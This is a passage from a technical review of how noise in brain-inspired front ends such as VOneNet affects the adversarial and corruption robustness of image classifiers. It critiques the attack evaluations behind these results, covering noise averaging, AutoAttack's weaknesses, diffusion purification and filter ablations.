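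where R is the expected count and z a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the noise is therefore R. Afterwards the model reverses the rescaling, so that the later layers receive values in their usual range.

At such low counts, the noise is large relative to the signal. A unit at the average count of 0.324 has a standard deviation of 0.57, more than twice the difference between its average response and its resting activity. Later layers therefore have to pool many units to extract information about the image. Even an inactive unit, with a resting count of 0.073, has a standard deviation of 0.27, so an attacker has no noiseless units to exploit.

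Dapello and colleagues had some freedom in choosing the 25-millisecond window, because nobody knows over what period the brain reads out V1. Over 200 milliseconds, the average spike count is 1.38, which makes the noise smaller relative to the response. They tried windows between these lengths and found only small differences in performance, but chose 25 milliseconds because shorter windows gave slightly better white-box accuracy. The noise level was therefore based on both biological measurements and model performance.

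They used Gaussian noise instead of true Poisson counts so that others could attack the network properly. Real spike counts jump from one whole number to the next, so a network built on them has no usable gradient, and an attack might fail for that reason alone. In the formula above, z does not depend on the image, so backpropagation can pass through the noise to the pixels. Gaussian noise is less realistic, however, because at the average count R′ is below zero on 28% of passes, and a spike count cannot be negative.

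A trained layer then reduces the 512 channels to the 64 that the rest of the network takes as input. In VOneResNet50, the version the group studied most, the rest is a ResNet50 without its first block. They trained it on ImageNet with the usual loss and no adversarial examples. The noise stayed on during both training and use, and the network gave its answer after a single noisy pass.

### Accuracy under attack and on damaged images

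Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with the plain ResNet50 and with two networks that other researchers had trained for robustness. One had undergone adversarial training. The other had learned from photographs with added noise, whose distribution an algorithm had optimised to confuse the network, and from photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. These were the results in 2020:

| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Mean of the three |
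|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 43.6% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 49.0% |
| Noise and style training | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 48.0% |

The V1 front end raised accuracy under white-box attack by almost 35 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Adversarial training protected slightly better but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. The front end also improved accuracy under white-box attack in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and CORnet-S, whose layers correspond to areas of the visual cortex.

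However, the comparison with adversarial training favours VOneNet more than it appears to. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to four grey levels, but the attacks in the test panel went no higher than one. It had lost clean accuracy in exchange for protection against stronger attacks than those tested, and a network trained against one grey level would probably have lost less. Dapello and colleagues chose their adversarially trained network from several publicly available ones because it did best on their combined tests, but none of the candidates had been trained for attacks as weak as theirs.

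Accuracy on common corruptions rose by only 1.2 points on average, because large gains on some corruptions were mostly offset by large losses on others. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images and from 26.1% to 35.7% on images blurred as if by frosted glass. It fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on foggy images and from 38.8% to 28.5% on images with reduced contrast.

### How hard the attackers tried

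The panel consisted of six PGD attacks, a weaker and a stronger one for each of the three measures of size. Dapello and colleagues set the weaker limits so that ordinary networks would differ in accuracy, and the stronger limits four times higher, where the accuracy of ordinary networks falls nearly to chance. The weaker L-infinity attack changes each pixel value by at most a quarter of a grey level, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would round every value back to the original. The attack works only because the program passes the unrounded values straight to the network.

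The 51.1% is somewhat hard to interpret because it averages over weak and strong attacks. VOneResNet50 kept between 62% and 65% accuracy under the three weaker attacks. Under the L-infinity attack of one grey level, it kept 30.3%, compared with 0.8% for the plain network. At four grey levels, it too was close to chance.

VOneResNet50 generally tolerated perturbations about four times as large as ResNet50 did at the same accuracy. MIT News' *Neuroscientists find a way to make object-recognition models perform better* (2020) described the new networks as "about four times more resistant" to mistakes, but the factor refers to the size of the perturbation, not the number of mistakes. Much larger attacks are common in this field. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) later tested attacks of eight grey levels on small photographs and found that the VOneBlock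 gave only slight robustness.

Attacks of four grey levels cut accuracy from 72% to almost nothing. By the bound on noisy responses described earlier, this is possible only if the attack shifts the front end's responses by roughly two standard deviations or more on some images. Noise of this size can't mask a shift that large from the later layers.

For smaller perturbations, the network may seem robust only because the attacker failed to find the best one. Dapello and colleagues checked this with an attack that averaged 10 samples of the noisy gradient at each of 64 steps. Compared with one sample per step, this lowered average accuracy from 52.8% to 51.1%, and accuracy against perturbations of one grey level from 36.4% to 30.3%.

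Four reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published comments on the work of Dapello and colleagues. One pointed out that dozens of earlier defences had later failed. This reviewer argued that 10 samples might be too few to reveal the true gradient, given Poisson-like noise and an average count of only 0.3. The steps were also small enough for the attack to get stuck, and PGD was the only attack used. Another reviewer could not tell how good the gradient estimates were.

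In October 2020, Dapello and colleagues added a section with further attack controls to their preprint. They varied the step size and the number of gradient samples on 500 images, with perturbations limited to one grey level. The strongest combination, with 128 samples per step, lowered accuracy from 29% to 26%. Most of the attack's improvement came with the first 16 samples. Extending the attack from 64 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by another half a percentage point, and restarting from 5 to 10 random points did not help.

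These checks make it unlikely that running the PGD attack slightly longer would have erased the gain, but they do not rule out a better attack of another kind. After seeing the new results, the critical reviewer of Dapello and colleagues' paper supported publication, partly because the group promised to release its code. The reviewer remained "somewhat skeptical", however, and thought the paper still lacked an explanation of why the VOneBlock should work.

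### Removing one part at a time

The VOneBlock combines several features of V1, any of which might have produced the gain. Dapello and colleagues therefore trained six more versions of VOneResNet50 from scratch, each with one part removed or changed. When they removed one type of cell, they replaced it with the other. They set the boundary between coarse and fine stripes at 2 cycles per degree. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the complete network.

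| Part removed or changed | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Filters for fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Filters for coarse stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Measured distributions of filters | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Without noise, white-box accuracy was 20.5%, only 4 points above the plain ResNet50. The difference noise made was clearest under the stronger attacks. At one grey level, accuracy was 30.3% with noise and about 1% without, and under the stronger L2 attack it was 44.3% with noise and about 4% without. The V1 filters alone therefore give almost no protection except against the weakest perturbations. The conference's acceptance note for the paper by Dapello and colleagues also identified noise as the most beneficial component.

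For the version in the last row of the table, Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' properties from uniform distributions over the same ranges, which made common and rare kinds of V1 neuron equally frequent. White-box accuracy did not fall, which is some evidence against the idea that close imitation of V1 matters. The network may need filters of roughly this kind, but it doesn't seem to need them in the proportions found in primates.

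Noise reduced accuracy on common corruptions, and nearly all of the loss came from two of the fifteen. Removing the noise raised accuracy by 12 points in fog and by 10 points on images with reduced contrast, nearly to the level of the plain ResNet50. The changes on the other thirteen corruptions cancelled out almost exactly. Fog and reduced contrast both weaken every edge in the picture, and a calculation with the spike counts shows why this is a problem for a noisy front end. At a third of the original contrast, a unit's average response above rest shrinks from 0.25 to 0.08 spikes. Its standard deviation shrinks only from 0.57 to 0.40, because the resting activity remains, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by about half.

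The adversarially trained network has no noise, yet it did even worse on these two corruptions, scoring 8.4% in fog and 10.2% at reduced contrast. We would expect this if both methods move the network from faint features to strong ones. The result also counts against simply equating strong features with the ones humans use, since Dapello and colleagues included the corruptions because people cope with them easily. Researchers who care mainly about corruptions have some reason to leave the noise out, and *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* did so when adapting the VOneBlock to smaller photographs.

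If noise accounts for most of the gain in robustness, it might produce the same gain in any network. To test this, Dapello and colleagues added the noise to a plain ResNet50 after its first block, where they rescaled the activity to the same spike counts. With V1 filters, noise raised the average of white-box and corruption accuracy by 14.6 points. In the plain ResNet50, noise raised this average by less than half as much. The filters alone raised it by 3.4 points, so combining filters and noise improved accuracy considerably more than the two separate gains added together.

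The group concluded that noise interacts with V1 features. But the two networks differ in more than their filters. ResNet50 learns the weights in front of the noise, so it may have learned to amplify its faint cues before the noise is added. Rescaling the average activity would not necessarily prevent this. A fairer test of the V1 filters would compare them with other fixed filters.

The first block of ResNet50 also had fewer channels than the VOneBlock (64 versus 512). This probably does not explain the result, because VOneNets with 64 or 128 channels had higher white-box accuracy than those with more, but clean and corruption accuracy improved as channels were added. One possible reason is that more units then carry the same faint feature, so later layers can average away their independent noise.

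### Switching the noise off

The removals show that noise is necessary for most of the gain, but not whether it changes what the network learns during training or only disturbs the attack afterwards. To test this, Dapello and colleagues took the VOneResNet50 they had trained with noise and switched the noise off, both while they computed the attack and while the network classified the attacked images.

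The network trained with noise kept more than half of its gain over ResNet50 when the noise was turned off for testing. Its white-box accuracy was therefore above roughly 34%, compared with 20.5% for the version trained without noise. Both networks were deterministic during testing and had the same V1 filters. They differed only in the weights of the later layers, so training with noise must have changed those weights in a way that made the network more robust.

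This result is hard to explain as a failure of the attack to cope with randomness, because every run gives the same gradient when the noise is off. The group also tried a second attack on the noise-free network, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. It gave nearly the same accuracies as PGD. This type of attack needs good gradients only near the boundary, so the agreement makes it less likely that the network had unusable gradients around the original images.

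The rest of the gain disappeared when the noise was removed, and it is harder to interpret. Some of it may have been real protection, because noise limits how much any small shift can change the answer. Some may have come from poor estimates of the gradient. The later layers had also been trained only on noisy input, so removing the noise could itself have lowered their accuracy under attack. The test therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much noise contributes while the network is in use.

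Dapello and colleagues concluded that noise leads the later layers to learn more robust representations. This describes the result fairly, but feature selection and generic smoothing predict it equally well, since both change the trained weights, which stay the same when the noise stops. Accuracy under attack can't show whether a network uses different features or responds less sharply to the same ones.

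The network with noise and style training also learned from noisy images, yet its white-box accuracy was only 17.3%, barely above that of the plain ResNet50. This suggests that the simplest form of smoothing, adding noise during training, is not enough by itself. But this network received noise on its pixels, with a different distribution and strength, and its training was meant to improve performance on corrupted images. It is therefore unclear whether the location of the noise, its size or the V1 filters made the difference.

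The noise-off result also appeared in networks trained on speech. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording, out of 793 possible words. A fixed model of the ear first turned the sound into a picture of its frequencies over time, and they added Gaussian noise to this picture. Networks trained with noise were more robust than those trained without it, even when the noise was off during the attack. Leaving it on made them more robust still, nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks.

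These hearing networks have no V1 filters, and they learn every layer that follows the model of the ear. So the benefit of training with noise does not depend on a simulated visual cortex. It might still depend on a fixed, brain-inspired stage before the noise, which the hearing and vision networks both have. Dapello and colleagues left the exact role of the V1 filters to future work.

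## Attacks that take the noise into account

The gradient that PGD follows in a noisy network changes on every pass, so when an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether no small perturbation fools the network or one exists that PGD did not find.

### Averaging a noisy gradient

Suppose brightening one pixel raises the loss by 1 unit on average over the noise, but the slope measured on a single pass has a standard deviation of 5. PGD for an L-infinity limit uses only the sign of the slope, and a single pass gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging k independent passes divides this standard deviation by √k, so the sign is right 84% of the time with 25 passes and 98% with 100.

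This averaging is the core of the noise-averaging attack, which the literature calls "expectation over transformation" because researchers first used it against random transformations of the image. Athalye and colleagues write it as

∇E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

where f is the classifier, t a random transformation and tᵢ the i-th random draw. For noise inside the network, each of the k passes uses fresh noise in the noisy layer.

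One defence attacked this way randomly set some units in each layer to zero and scaled up the others. Its designers had tested it with a single step along a single noisy gradient. Averaging the gradient over ten samples at each step cut its accuracy to 9% at an L-infinity limit of about four grey levels and to 0% at eight. Another defence randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its accuracy was 32.8% under its designers' strongest attack, and they had dismissed averaging over many more random draws as computationally impossible. An attack that used averaging reduced the accuracy to 0%.

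Averaging requires more computation, but Athalye and colleagues do not count that as robustness. A perturbation that takes ten seconds to find instead of one still fools the network.

### Random defences that fell to ordinary attacks

Many of these defences can be broken without averaging. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) re-examined five random defences that others had broken with averaging, including the two above. Its attacks used one gradient sample per step and adjusted only the number and size of the steps. They still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against random resizing, the attack used 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 for the earlier attack.

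A long attack with small steps already averages out noise. In the single-pixel example, 100 steps that each have a 58% chance of going the right way move the pixel about 16 steps in the right direction, give or take 10. Explicit averaging helps only when the noise is too strong for the steps alone to average out. Gao and colleagues found such a case with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on the pixels, where 100 steps with ten samples each forced a chosen wrong label on 40.3% of images, against 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one sample each. Averaging also lowered VOneNet's accuracy under attack by several points, which places it among the strongly randomised networks.

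### Learning to ignore the noise

Gao and colleagues raise a different objection to defences that have enough randomness. A random transformation lowers the accuracy of a network that has never seen transformed images, so the defender trains the network on them. This training rewards the network for giving the same answer whichever transformation is applied. As the network gets better at this, the randomness protects it less. If it learns this perfectly, then F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every transformation t, so the network behaves the same with or without the defence, and any perturbation that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one.

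They prove a version of this for a very simple classifier. An "image" is a single number x, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier answers by the sign of x, and the attacker can shift x by up to ε. The defence adds a Gaussian random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The mean of 1 represents the way transformations move images away from those the network knows. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these values:

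| Stage | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Right answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Threshold adjusted to the noise | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Vote over many passes | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column of the table. Adding noise raises it, retraining removes part of the gain, and voting removes the rest. They conclude that such defences look robust only because they introduce errors.

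The middle column supports them, since the noise never improves accuracy under attack. But it also shows that the example does not fully explain VOneNet's results. VOneNet's accuracy under attack rose by almost 35 points while its clean accuracy fell by 4, and extra errors on clean images cannot produce that result.

Gao and colleagues also found the effect in real networks, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They applied up to six random image transformations in a row. This defence stopped many attacks before the network had trained on transformed images, but was nearly useless afterwards. With strong Gaussian noise on the pixels instead, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen label on a network that had not trained on noisy images. Attacks succeeded much more often after that training, though the defence did not fail completely.

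In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a shorter account of the same work, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker who can only query the network a limited number of times. Apart from the certificates that randomized smoothing provides, they found no evidence that random pre-processing works against white-box attacks.

### Does the argument apply to noise inside a network?

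The central step still applies. If the later layers give the same answer for every draw of the noise, leaving the noise on adds nothing. But the network could still be less fragile than one trained without noise.

In the one-number example, training can only move a threshold, so perfect training recovers the original classifier. A real network can also change which features it uses. In the earlier example with strong and faint cues, training with noise moved the weight to the strong cue, and that change would remain if the noise stopped.

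Noise also differs from a transformation such as rotation. A network can learn to ignore rotations and still react to a tiny change in the pixels, because no rotation resembles that change. With Gaussian noise on a layer, every shift that an attacker can cause in the layer's response is also a possible draw of the noise. Learning to ignore the noise therefore means learning to ignore some perturbations. The protection is limited, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction, but it belongs to the trained weights. (Perfect invariance is impossible here anyway. Gaussian noise can turn any response into any other, so a classifier that never changed its answer would have to give every image the same label.)

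The most direct way to answer Gao and colleagues is to test the network with the noise off. VOneNet kept more than half of its robustness gain under those conditions. Their argument still applies to the rest of the gain, which was present only with the noise on.

Other networks fail the same test. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, froze the weights of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and trained small extra modules inside it, using attacked images with Gaussian noise added to the pixels. Under a standard set of attacks, the new network's accuracy was 70.0% with the noise on and 37.4% with it off. The original network, which had no noise, scored 47.0%. Without noise, the modules therefore made the network easier to attack, so the whole gain depended on noise during use. Unfamiliarity with noiseless images probably doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy on unattacked images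 was still 81.9% without the noise.

### Why AutoAttack is a poor test of noisy networks

Those scores come from AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that many researchers run with fixed settings to compare defences. Its standard version combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested it on a defence that applies a random series of image transformations and averages the network's predictions. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 16 for Imagenette.

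| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with noise averaging | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with noise averaging | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, AutoAttack made the defence look almost perfect when it had nearly no robustness. One cause is that AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. This saves time with a deterministic network, which will give the same wrong answer again. But a random network may have been wrong only because of the noise on that run, and it often classifies the same image correctly when the noise is resampled. AutoAttack has a separate mode for random networks, which averages 20 gradient samples, but it was an even weaker attack here and left accuracy at 88.6%.

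Ordinary averaging over the noise also failed to reveal most of the network's weakness. Sitawarin and colleagues improved on it in three ways. They replaced the usual loss with the gap between the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, averaging the scores over the random draws. They reduced the part of the gradient that passes through the network's residual blocks, relative to the part that passes through the connections that skip them. They also added momentum, so that each step depends partly on the gradients of earlier steps. Adding only momentum lowered accuracy to 23%, while making only the other two changes lowered it to 51%. Attacks were generally stronger when their gradients varied less between draws.

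Dapello and colleagues attacked the noisy VOneNet only with PGD, so a different loss or added momentum might lower its accuracy further. VOneNet's noise is simpler than a chain of image transformations, so any overestimate of its robustness is probably smaller than on Imagenette, but their attack controls aren't enough to determine its size.

### Scoring a network that changes its answers

The measured robustness of a noisy network depends on how its answers over repeated passes are scored. If a network misclassifies an attacked image on 20% of passes, its average accuracy on that image is 80%. If a single wrong answer in ten passes counts as a failure, the network succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a single right answer in ten counts as a success, it succeeds almost every time, as it does under a majority vote over many passes.

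Average accuracy is a suitable measure when an attacker gets one try and cannot predict the noise. To measure it, the tester fixes the attacked image and runs the network on it several times with fresh noise. Sitawarin and colleagues used ten runs. If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error, the strict rule, which counts any error as a failure, is more realistic. Sitawarin and colleagues note that the best attack would then be different too, since it would no longer target the average. The strict rule also lowers a noisy network's accuracy on clean images, so a fair comparison uses the same rule for those images.

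For some results, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, which is the rule most favourable to the defender. Accuracy still fell to 0% for random resizing and below 10% for the defence that zeroed units, so both defences fail under any of these definitions.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Many recent defences add noise to the image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images step by step. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, describe how estimates of robust accuracy fell for the best-known version, DiffPure. Its designers reported 70.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but two later groups estimated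 about 46%, one of them using PGD with noise averaging and full gradients.

Yuezhang and Wei tested a purifier with 86% clean accuracy against attacks limited to eight grey levels. Its accuracy fell to 71.9% under PGD, to 59.3% with noise averaging, and to 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise draws. They call the last figure the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, in which the randomness hides useful gradients from the attacker. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gave the attacker the exact noise values, and found that purifiers lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew every value.

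Not all of the difference should be called gradient masking. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can tailor the perturbation to it, whereas a real attacker needs one perturbation that works for most draws. Such a perturbation may not exist, however good the gradients are. The bound on noisy responses described earlier relies on the same unpredictability and also fails if the attacker knows the noise. A test with known noise removes this protection, so the 23.7% figure is better read as a lower estimate for a system that draws fresh noise each time.

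The robustness that remains when an attacker knows the noise comes from a form of smoothing. Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, increasing the L2 distance from 1.1 to 3.6, which contradicts the idea that it restores the clean image. But with the noise fixed, purification shrank a cloud of slightly different images to about a quarter of its original radius. Purifiers that shrank these clouds more were more robust.

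The scoring rule and the type of perturbation also affect the results. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimates the worst-case accuracy of a diffusion purifier at 14.1% after 100 steps of PGD, on 64 images it had classified correctly before the attack. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% accuracy under smooth, low-frequency perturbations, although a newer purifier was much more robust. Perceptual similarity guides those perturbations instead of the usual size limits, so the 0.0% figure isn't comparable with the others.

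### Noise and adversarial training in 2026

Noise without adversarial training remains a weak defence on CIFAR-10. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the pixels during both training and use. This raised accuracy under PGD, with a perturbation limit of about eight grey levels, from 0.2% to 25.5%, but accuracy fell to 12.0% when the attack averaged over the noise. On a set of larger photographs, with stronger noise and half the perturbation limit, averaging only lowered accuracy from 38.2% to 36.1%. The share of the gain that averaging removes therefore depends heavily on the setting.

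Noise inside the network does not yet match adversarial training. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added correlated noise to a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. The network kept 57% accuracy under PGD, compared with 74% with adversarial training. They don't describe averaging over the noise in the attack, so the true gap may be larger.

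Noise works better as an addition to adversarial training. Stalder and colleagues combined it with repeated bilateral filtering, which smooths an image but preserves its edges. Their largest network scored 74.3% under AutoAttack and 73.0% with noise averaging. The best purely adversarially trained network they cite scored 73.7%, but it was about twice as large and had trained on ten times as much synthetic data. It also had higher clean accuracy (93.7% against 90.1%). The combination saves computation but isn't clearly more robust than the best network, and even the 73.0% is uncertain because of AutoAttack's record on random defences.

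Ye and colleagues report a larger advance. With a bilateral filter added after training, their network scored 76.1% under AutoAttack, 29 points above the adversarially trained network they started from. Their measurements give reasons to doubt this score. Before they added the filter, gradients from different noise draws were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.001. If the gradients have similar lengths, an attacker must average roughly 1,000 samples per step before the shared direction is as large as the remaining error. The averaging tests stopped at 30 samples, when accuracy without the filter was still falling, from 74.9% with 5 samples to 68.7% with 30.

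With the filter, accuracy levelled off at about 80% under PGD, but an attack that used only the network's outputs, not its gradients, lowered it to 75.7%. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign, because an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it. Near-perpendicular gradients could also mean that no single perturbation works for many noise draws, which would be real protection. Deciding between these explanations requires stronger attacks than Ye and colleagues ran.

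### Checks for a claim about a noisy network

- **Averaging:** the tester increases the number of noise samples per step until accuracy stops falling, and reports how well gradients from different draws agree.
- **Other attacks:** the evaluation includes a different loss and momentum, and doesn't rely on AutoAttack alone.
- **Warning signs:** attacks without gradients do no better than white-box attacks, and accuracy falls to zero as the size limit grows.
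- **Scoring:** the report states how many passes each image gets and which answers count, and gives clean accuracy by the same rule.
- **Noise off:** the tester removes the noise from both the attack and the test, and compares the result with that of a network trained without noise.
- **Baseline:** the comparison includes an adversarially trained network of similar size, trained for the same perturbation limit.

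## Changing the front end or the kind of noise

Dapello and colleagues' experiments left open whether the filters in front of the noise had to resemble V1 or just be fixed. Later studies varied the parts separately by putting other fixed filters in front of the noise, changing the noise behind the same filters, or leaving the noise out.

### Wavelets in place of V1 filters

Su and Kempe built small CIFAR-10 networks with three convolutional layers and replaced the first layer with a fixed front end. They tried the VOneBlock, random weights, and the scattering transform, which is a mathematical construction that uses no data from brains. The scattering transform filters the image with wavelets (short wave patterns of several widths and orientations), takes the magnitude of each response, filters the result again in the same way, and averages over small neighbourhoods.

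They tested the networks with PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels, the customary limit for CIFAR-10, using 20 steps and averaging over 10 noise samples per step. In the table below, "VOneBlock" noise is Dapello and colleagues' version. "Proportional" noise has a variance equal to the unit's response, without the VOneBlock's rescaling to spike counts. "Constant" noise has the same standard deviation in every unit.

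| Front end | Noise | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| VOneBlock | VOneBlock | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock | Proportional | 63.4% | 0.7% | 10.6% |
| VOneBlock | Constant, 0.35 | 63.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Scattering | None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scattering | Proportional | 58.6% | 4.1% | 22.9% |
| Scattering | Constant, 0.10 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
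| Scattering | Constant, 0.15 | 50.8% | 24.0% | 41.4% |
| Random weights | VOneBlock | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Random weights | Constant, 0.35 | 64.5% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under PGD, the VOneBlock with its own noise kept 9.5% accuracy. Random guessing would give 10%, but a successful attack pushes accuracy well below that, so Su and Kempe call the robustness slight but genuine. The scattering transform with constant noise reached about 24%, but its clean accuracy fell considerably. With noise of 0.10, its clean accuracy was within about two points of the VOneBlock's, and its accuracy under PGD was still more than twice as high. The adversarially trained network did better than both.

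The AutoAttack figures are not a reliable measure of robustness, although they give a different ranking, with the scattering transform well ahead of adversarial training. AutoAttack includes refined versions of PGD, so it should normally leave a network with less accuracy than plain PGD does, as it did with all four networks that had no noise. But it left all 14 noisy networks with more accuracy than PGD did, probably because it stops at the first wrong answer. The accuracy left after an attack is only an upper limit on robustness, so the lower of the two figures is the better estimate. Even the PGD figures may be too high, since 20 steps with 10 samples each is a modest attack on a network this noisy.

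### The networks received different amounts of noise

Su and Kempe found that the VOneBlock lost its robustness when they simplified its noise, and concluded that both the rescaling and the dependence on activity seemed indispensable. But the simpler kinds of noise were also weaker. With their settings, a unit with response z receives VOneBlock noise with a standard deviation of

√(0.35z + 0.07) / 0.35.

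The noise therefore has a standard deviation of 0.76 in a silent unit and 1.6 in a unit at 0.324 spikes, the average that the rescaling aims for. The strongest constant noise tried on the VOneBlock was 0.35, less than half the original level in even a silent unit. Proportional noise is about half as strong as VOneBlock noise at the average response and disappears in silent units. These results could mean that the VOneBlock needs noise that grows with activity, or equally that it needs more noise than the simpler versions supplied.

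The scattering networks allow a better comparison because proportional noise and constant noise of 0.10 reduced their clean accuracy by about the same amount. Their accuracy under PGD was 20.7% with constant noise and 4.1% with proportional noise. This fits the earlier calculation about silent units, which an attacker can exploit when their noise is too small to hide a change. If this explanation is right, the VOneBlock benefits from the resting activity in its noise formula, which keeps quiet units noisy, and may not benefit from the Poisson-like growth in noise.

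The comparison between the two front ends also has problems. The VOneBlock produced 524,288 noisy values per image and the scattering transform 15,552, so later layers could average the VOneBlock's noise over about 34 times as many independent samples. Su and Kempe also used the VOneBlock's default settings, designed for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, on images of 32 by 32. Their results show that a front end can support robustness without measurements from monkeys, but the size of the scattering transform's lead may be weak evidence about wavelets themselves.

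The networks with random weights are the closest to the fixed-filter control missing from the VOneNet experiments. With VOneBlock noise, they had almost no robustness, but the noise was probably weak relative to the random filters' responses, since it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 5.8 points for the V1 filters. Constant noise of 0.35 lowered their clean accuracy by 4 points and still did not make them robust. This makes it less likely that adding noise to any fixed filters is enough for robustness, although Su and Kempe did not try stronger noise.

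### V1 filters without any noise

In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira removed the noise from the VOneBlock and varied only how they drew its filters. One version drew the filters' properties from distributions measured in primate V1, while the other drew each property uniformly and independently over the same range. They placed each version in front of a ResNet18 and trained four copies of each network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

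Average accuracy over the fifteen common corruptions was 23.9% with the measured distributions and 21.8% with the uniform ones, a relative drop of 8.7%. The plain ResNet18 averaged 22.1%, so adding uniformly drawn V1 filters did not improve accuracy on the corruptions. The measured distributions did better than the uniform ones on clean images and on every corruption, and the largest gain among the corruptions was on JPEG compression (36.8% against 32.6%).

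Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to the mix of filters. In V1, a neuron's preferred stripe width is related to the size of its filter, so some combinations are rare. Drawing the two properties independently produces these combinations anyway, including many very small filters for fine stripes, which respond strongly and so have a large influence on the next layer. For the kinds of filter that both versions had, the next layer learned similar weights (r = 0.75). But when they measured each kind's influence by multiplying its weights by the number of filters and their average response, the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.18).

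Neither version had noise and the study included no adversarial attacks, so the result covers only the effect of features on robustness to common corruptions. In Dapello and colleagues' similar test with noise, uniform sampling lowered accuracy on corruptions but not under attack. Both experiments suggest that the measured proportions help somewhat with common corruptions. Comparing two distributions is not enough to support the word "necessary" in the title, because a third distribution with no basis in biology might do as well if it avoided the tiny filters for fine stripes.

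Different V1 filters also help with different kinds of image corruption. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) trained eight versions of VOneNet on Tiny ImageNet, including one without noise and one with noise below the Poisson level. Each beat the plain network on at least one of the four groups of corruptions, but none beat it on all four. Averaging the outputs of all eight raised accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 38% without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Averaging eight copies of the standard VOneNet helped less, so the variety of front ends contributed to the improvement.

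Baidya and colleagues then trained single networks to imitate the combined outputs of the eight networks. A VOneNet without noise learned much of the improvement and did 13% better, in relative terms, than the plain network on corrupted images. The standard noisy VOneNet gained little from the same training. Noise therefore seems to hinder a network from learning another network's robustness to common corruptions.

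### Adding a retina and thalamus

The VOneBlock filters the image as though V1 were connected directly to the pixels. In the brain, the signal first passes through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus that relays it to the cortex. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* added a noise-free model of these two stages. On Tiny ImageNet, this model alone raised a ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 12.7%, V1 filters alone by 10.3%, and both together by 18.1%.

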